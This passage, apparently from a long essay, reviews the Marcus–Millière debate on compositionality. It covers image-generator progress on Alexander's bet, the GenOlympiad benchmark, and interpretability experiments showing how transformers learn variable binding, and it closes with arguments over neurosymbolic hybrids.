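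Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, from July 2025, gives the later results.

| Date of pictures | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, confirmed by the bet's referee |

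GPT-4o got all five right on the first attempt. It still made mistakes on a harder prompt, which combined a fox in lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a given headline and a raven holding a key.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won and called GPT-4o "markedly better than DALL-E 2", but denied that it had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, he argued, and could have been in the training data. He also found new failures within a few minutes. In one test, he asked for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and GPT-4o failed four times in a row. He predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

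Contamination can't fully explain GPT-4o's success. Marcus himself reports that it correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub balancing a red basketball on a blue frisbee, a variation on one of the old prompts. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten got a good picture of a horse riding a cowboy from ChatGPT, though the chatbot first suggested a different scene.

The new failures were also of a different kind. In the first picture of the stage, Marcus objected to the number of arms, heads and wheels, but not to who was carrying what. A three-headed bear does require the model to combine a number with a body part, but the argument about the horse began with a confusion of roles.

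### Image models in 2026

Simple tests no longer separate the best models. On GenEval, a 2023 benchmark that covers things like colours, relations and small numbers of objects, scores have risen from 0.61 to about 0.90. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, therefore collected 801 much harder prompts, such as a compass on a boat whose needle points towards the setting sun, or 23 dice that add up to 131. Google's Nano Banana Pro did best among the dedicated image models, but it satisfied every requirement on only 23.9% of the scorable tasks. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 reached 14.9%.

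Many of these prompts require arithmetic, physics or factual knowledge, so the low scores don't measure compositionality alone. Nano Banana Pro scored 27.8% in the category closest to "horse rides astronaut", which asks for scenes that contradict common sense, such as a football team celebrating its defeat.

Rewording prompts matters as much as it did in 2022, but a language model can now do it. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. On prompts with a hidden calculation, like the one about the dice, the score rose from 6.5% to 55.8%, presumably because the language model did the calculation first. On spatial and three-dimensional reasoning, the score fell from 18.4% to 12.5%. By Marcus's reasoning, the image model alone still fails to understand many plain prompts, but the language model that makes up for this is also a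 neural network, not a built-in grammar.

Spatial relations are also the hardest case when researchers control the training data. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports that attaching attributes was easiest for diffusion models, followed by counting and then spatial relations. The models got worse at unseen combinations as more combinations were missing from training. The paper calls this a fundamental limitation of current diffusion models. That may be too strong, since Redhardt and colleagues found with a much simpler network that generalization depends on how well the training tasks cover the possible combinations.

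The progress since 2022 shows that the failures of DALL-E 2 were not a fixed limit of deep learning. It does not refute Marcus's more careful claim that expecting such systems to be "fully sensitive" to syntax was wishful thinking. The progress went the way Millière expected, but it does not confirm his explanation, because developers changed the designs and the training data as well as the scale between DALL-E 2 and GPT-4o. Alexander's "normal progress" covers all of these changes. Finding out what each one contributed would require varying them one at a time, as Saharia and colleagues did with the encoder.

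GPT-6 Astra, a language model rather than an image generator, got the highest score on GenOlympiad, 40.5%. It wrote a computer program for each prompt, and the program drew the picture. Such a program explicitly binds values to variables, the sort of mechanism Marcus says AI needs. But the program is the model's output, and a network that has learned to write it doesn't necessarily have symbolic rules built in.

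## What happens inside the network, and whether symbols must be built in

Marcus's case for AI systems that bind values to variables goes back to his first book, *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). A rule like "y is twice x" works for any number because the operation doesn't depend on the value of x. A network that has only learned to pair 2 with 4 and 3 with 6 might give a poor answer for 1,000. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus still counts explicit variables, and operations over them, among three symbolic ideas he considers indispensable. He argues there that neural networks are good at learning but weak at generalization, and that symbolic systems are the other way round.

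*How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) summarises Marcus's diagnosis that neural networks cannot bind parts into structures and then recover them. Recovering the parts matters as much as binding them. It's easy to combine two colours and two cubes into one list of numbers, but the list is of little use if nothing can recover which cube was red.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, count Marcus among the theorists who accept that networks could in principle behave systematically, but who think such networks would merely implement a classical architecture. This is the second horn of the 1988 dilemma. In 2022, Marcus argued against Yann LeCun, another founder of deep learning, that how a system comes to manipulate symbols is a separate question from how it works. On this view, a network that learned to manipulate symbols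 would still be a hybrid, which makes Marcus's position harder to refute.

### Combining parts without containing them

In his workshop talk, Millière argued against the assumption that a combined representation must contain the representations of its parts. In classical constituency, RED CUBE contains RED and CUBE, much as the expression "3 × 7" contains a 3 and a 7. Millière contrasted this with derivation, in which a composition function takes the representations of the parts and produces a new one. For example, multiplying 3 by 7 gives 21, which can be factored back into 3 and 7 even though neither digit appears in "21". He argued that networks can learn suitable composition functions from data, and concluded that "compositionality does not require constituent structure".

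Tensor products, which Smolensky proposed for this purpose in 1990, illustrate how such a function might work, though Millière's account doesn't depend on them. Let red be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), and let top be (1, 0) and bottom (0, 1). Adding the colours of a red cube and a blue cube gives (1, 1), whichever is on top. Multiplying each number in a colour's list by each number in a place's list binds the colour to the place and gives a 2×2 matrix. Adding the matrices for the two cubes gives a different result for each arrangement.

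| Row of the matrix | Red cube on top | Blue cube on top |
|---|---|---|
| Red (top, bottom) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Blue (top, bottom) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

We find the colour on top by multiplying each row by the list for "top", number by number, and adding up the products. The first arrangement gives (1, 0), which is red, and the other gives (0, 1), which is blue.

With these simple lists, the parts are still visible in the matrix, since its first column is just the colour on top. If top is instead (0.8, 0.6) and bottom is (−0.6, 0.8), the matrix for red on top has the rows (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), and neither column is the list for red or for blue. Multiplying the matrix by "top" still returns exactly (1, 0), the list for red. If the lists for the two places overlapped, the result would be mostly red with some blue mixed in.

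Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that parts which are merely recoverable cannot affect what a system does. They argued that a classical system contains the symbol RED, which can therefore affect what happens next, while Smolensky's matrix does not contain it. Answering them requires evidence that information about the parts influences what a network does.

Millière proposes attention as the binding mechanism. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each position in the text and updates it from layer to layer. The units that carry out attention, called attention heads, copy information from one position's list to another's. They can write different kinds of information into different portions of the list, called subspaces, so the list for the word "cube" can also hold "red". In 2022, Millière called this "soft" variable binding.

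Induction heads, for example, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. If a text has mentioned "Zorbel Quint" once, an induction head makes "Quint" more likely after the next "Zorbel". This works even for names that never occurred in training, so the operation doesn't depend on the particular content. That independence is much of what Marcus wants from a variable.

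### A transformer that learned to follow variables

Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on short computer programs to test whether it could learn variable binding without having it built in. A simplified program might contain the lines k = 2, j = k, b = j and w = j, and end with a query for the value of w. The network has to trace w to j, j to k and k to 2, while ignoring the distractor b = j. The real programs had 16 assignments and a query, and the answer was one to four steps away. They made long distractor chains common so that the network could not succeed by picking the number at the end of the longest chain.

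They generated 500,000 programs and used 450,000 for training and 49,000 for the final test. The transformer had 37.8 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and had not previously been trained on language or code.

The network's accuracy rose in three phases. During the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the network began using a shortcut, giving the number on the first line or sometimes the second. This worked surprisingly well because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. In the last phase, accuracy rose above 99.9%. Five more training runs with different random starting points went through the same phases.

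The network had not simply memorised the programs. Wu and colleagues trained another one without 10% of the combinations of variable and number, such as k = 2, and it did about as well. This is a fairly mild test on the scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994, which Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*. On that scale, "weak" systematicity means handling new combinations of words in familiar positions, while "strong" systematicity requires handling words in positions they never had in training. Leaving out k = 2 tests the weak kind, since k still appears to the left of other equals signs and 2 to the right. The results on longer chains are more impressive, because the original network remained highly accurate on chains of up to 13 steps, as long as the answer wasn't on the first two lines.

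To find out how the network did this, the researchers swapped its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a program. For example, they would run the network on a program with the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, where the task is to find z, and on a copy with 3 in place of 8. They would then run it on the original again, but replace the activations at one place in the network with those from the copy. If the answer changed from 8 to 3, that place carried the number the network relied on.

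These swaps traced the number along the chain, from the 8 to the b in "q = b", then to the q in "z = q", and finally to the question. A few attention heads did most of the copying. One of them worked on both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network partly reuses one procedure. In programs with four steps, the trace disappeared after the second step, so it is less clear how the network handles those.

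In a finer version of the experiment, Wu and colleagues swapped only some of the information at a position. They identified one subspace that carried numbers and another that carried variable names. Swapping the numbers had the intended effect in 92% of cases, and swapping the names did in 87%. The network therefore keeps a variable largely separate from its value, as binding requires. This also partly answers Fodor and McLaughlin, because changing these parts changes the network's output, even though they are patterns in a long list of numbers rather than separate symbols.

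The network never lost its early shortcut. When the answer is on the first line, it still sends that number straight to the end, and it uses its general mechanism only when the shortcut would fail. Because of this shortcut, accuracy on programs with the answer on the first line fell sharply when they had fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. Someone writing a program to look up variables would have no reason to include such a shortcut, so the network didn't learn a clean symbolic program.

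Wu and colleagues also looked for a complete table of variables and their values. They trained simple classifiers to read the table from the activations at the end of each line, and the best one got the whole table right only 8.9% of the time. They infer that the network tracks only the bindings it needs. But this transformer processes text from left to right and the question comes last, so the activations on earlier lines can't depend on which variable the question will name. It seems more likely that each line carries its own value and that the network never collects the values in one place.

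The experiment shows that a transformer can learn variable binding from examples. But the model was small and was trained on a single task, using synthetic data with chains of at most four steps, so the result doesn't show that large language models bind variables the same way when they process ordinary text.

### Binding in real language models

Some evidence also comes from real language models. If a text says that Ann lives in Oslo and Ben lives in Lima, a model has to track who lives where. Millière and Buckner describe a mechanism for this that Feng and Steinhardt discovered. The model adds one vector, or list of numbers, to its representations of both Ann and Oslo, and a different one to those of Ben and Lima. These "binding ID" vectors mark which person goes with which city.

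According to Wu and colleagues, Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of two families, Pythia and LLaMA. They could also transfer the vectors from one task to another. Dai and colleagues later changed which attributes a model assigned to which entity by editing a related subspace. Like the experiment with the small transformer, this is causal evidence, but the tasks involved only a few entities and attributes.

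A model can have such a mechanism and still give wrong answers. In another study that Wu and colleagues summarise, the internal bindings remained accurate even when bias or a deliberate attack made the model's output unfaithful to the text. Millière and Buckner cite similar evidence on logical reasoning, where what the model has learned about the world can override a general mechanism for syllogisms. The image generators likewise could draw a mouse chasing a boy but not a mouse chasing a cat. Marcus is right that such errors make a system unreliable, but they don't show that it lacks a binding mechanism.

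### An alternative to symbols or a version of them

These findings count against the idea that engineers have to build variables in, because the network learned from examples alone what to store, where to store it and how to follow a chain. A sceptic could reply that attention already provides much of the mechanism, and Wu and colleagues themselves say that a transformer can be seen as having a form of read/write memory, but the network still had to learn how to use that memory.

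If anything, these results support Marcus's claim that reliable generalization needs operations over variables, since the small transformer's accuracy rose from 56% to over 99.9% as it acquired them. Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 dilemma relied on the claim that systematic behaviour requires systematic representations. Vegner and colleagues explain that overcoming this challenge would therefore require a network that behaves systematically without such representations. Wu and colleagues found systematic behaviour and structured representations together, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected.

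Millière's case depends on whether structured representations have to be classical ones, and in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) he argues that they don't. Binding in transformers is "fuzzy", because the subspaces do not always work like separate memory slots, and variables and values are only partly independent. Defenders of the "language of thought" hypothesis, which holds that thinking uses sentence-like mental symbols, could still say that this counts. Millière replies that this would make the hypothesis trivial, since any structured representation would then qualify. If its defenders require something more specific, such as discrete symbols with strict binding, what researchers have found in networks may not fit.

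This is a good argument against the claim that networks merely implement a classical system, but a weaker one against the claim that they do so approximately. By Millière and Buckner's criterion, part of a network implements an algorithm if its states correspond to the algorithm's variables and changing either has corresponding effects. They add that the correspondence is usually imperfect but can still help explain and predict what a network does. The success rates of 92% and 87% seem to reflect such an imperfect correspondence. The remaining failures may be due to fuzzy binding or to errors in how the researchers identified the subspaces.

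A classicist could also point out that voltages in a computer chip vary continuously, yet nobody concludes that computers don't use symbols. But engineers design chips to force the voltages into two separate states, so treating them as exact symbols almost never gives a wrong prediction. The small transformer, with its leftover shortcut, is much further from this reliability.

Some of Millière's allies are more willing to talk about symbols. One task in Smolensky and colleagues' *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) is to turn passive sentences into logical form, for example "the cat was chased by the dog" into chase(dog, cat). The paper presents experimental evidence that transformers can do what this requires, including variable binding. Pavlick, in *What came first, the sum or the parts?* (2025), thinks the evidence points to a middle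 ground and resists classifying every system as either compositional or associative. A network that follows chains of variables but also keeps an old shortcut fits that middle ground well.

Millière's wording has changed. In 2022 he said that compositionality doesn't need constituent structure. In the May 2023 abstract in Umeå University's *Compositionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), he credited language models with a "structured representational format" that falls short of a classical architecture. In a talk of the same title at the Australian National University (ANU), he went further and attributed "representations with constituent structure" to networks, though without discrete symbols. The talk probably took place around mid-2024, because ANU's *Philosophy Departmental Seminars* lists it next to Rudolph's *Engineering Conceptual Prototypes* (2024), which Monash University hosted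 in May 2024.

This change is partly one of terminology. In 2022 "constituent structure" apparently meant the classical kind, which he has never accepted that networks need. But in the later wording he also concedes that the parts survive in some form, which is closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded. He moves closer again in the 2025 paper with Wu and Geiger, which Millière and his coauthors present as a bridge between the two traditions, writing that transformers can "implement systematic variable binding". In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner write that it "remains a matter of debate" whether such findings amount to a classical architecture. This may only describe the state of the field, so it isn't necessarily a retreat from his own view.

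### Marcus's case for hybrids today

Marcus's recent arguments are more about whole systems than about the inside of a network. He considers OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 accidental vindications of hybrid architectures, because they do better when they can write code and have an ordinary, symbolic program run it. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) call hybrids the most promising way to combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning, particularly where a system must be explainable and trustworthy. They think large models still have trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning.

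Other researchers disagree. Scientific American quotes LeCun as saying that neurosymbolic methods are "incompatible" with how neural networks learn. It also quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who thinks that adding a more hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake". LeCun's objection seems too strong, given how well language models already work with code.

Language models have also become very good at mathematics, which relies heavily on variables. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* discusses a model that found a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for almost 90 years. This result makes it hard to argue that a system built around a neural network can't do advanced algebra. But we can't tell from it how much of the symbolic work happens inside the network, because a model can also write out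 equations step by step or run code.

Marcus's case for hybrids also depends on how broadly he defines them. If every system that uses both neural networks and symbols is a hybrid, however it came to use them, then a language model that runs code is one. The small transformer may be one too, if its learned binding counts as symbol manipulation. Under that definition, the success of hybrids gives engineers no reason to build symbols into the network. A more useful claim would be that a network with built-in variables needs less data, or makes fewer mistakes, than an otherwise similar network that has to learn them. Wu and colleagues did not make that comparison.
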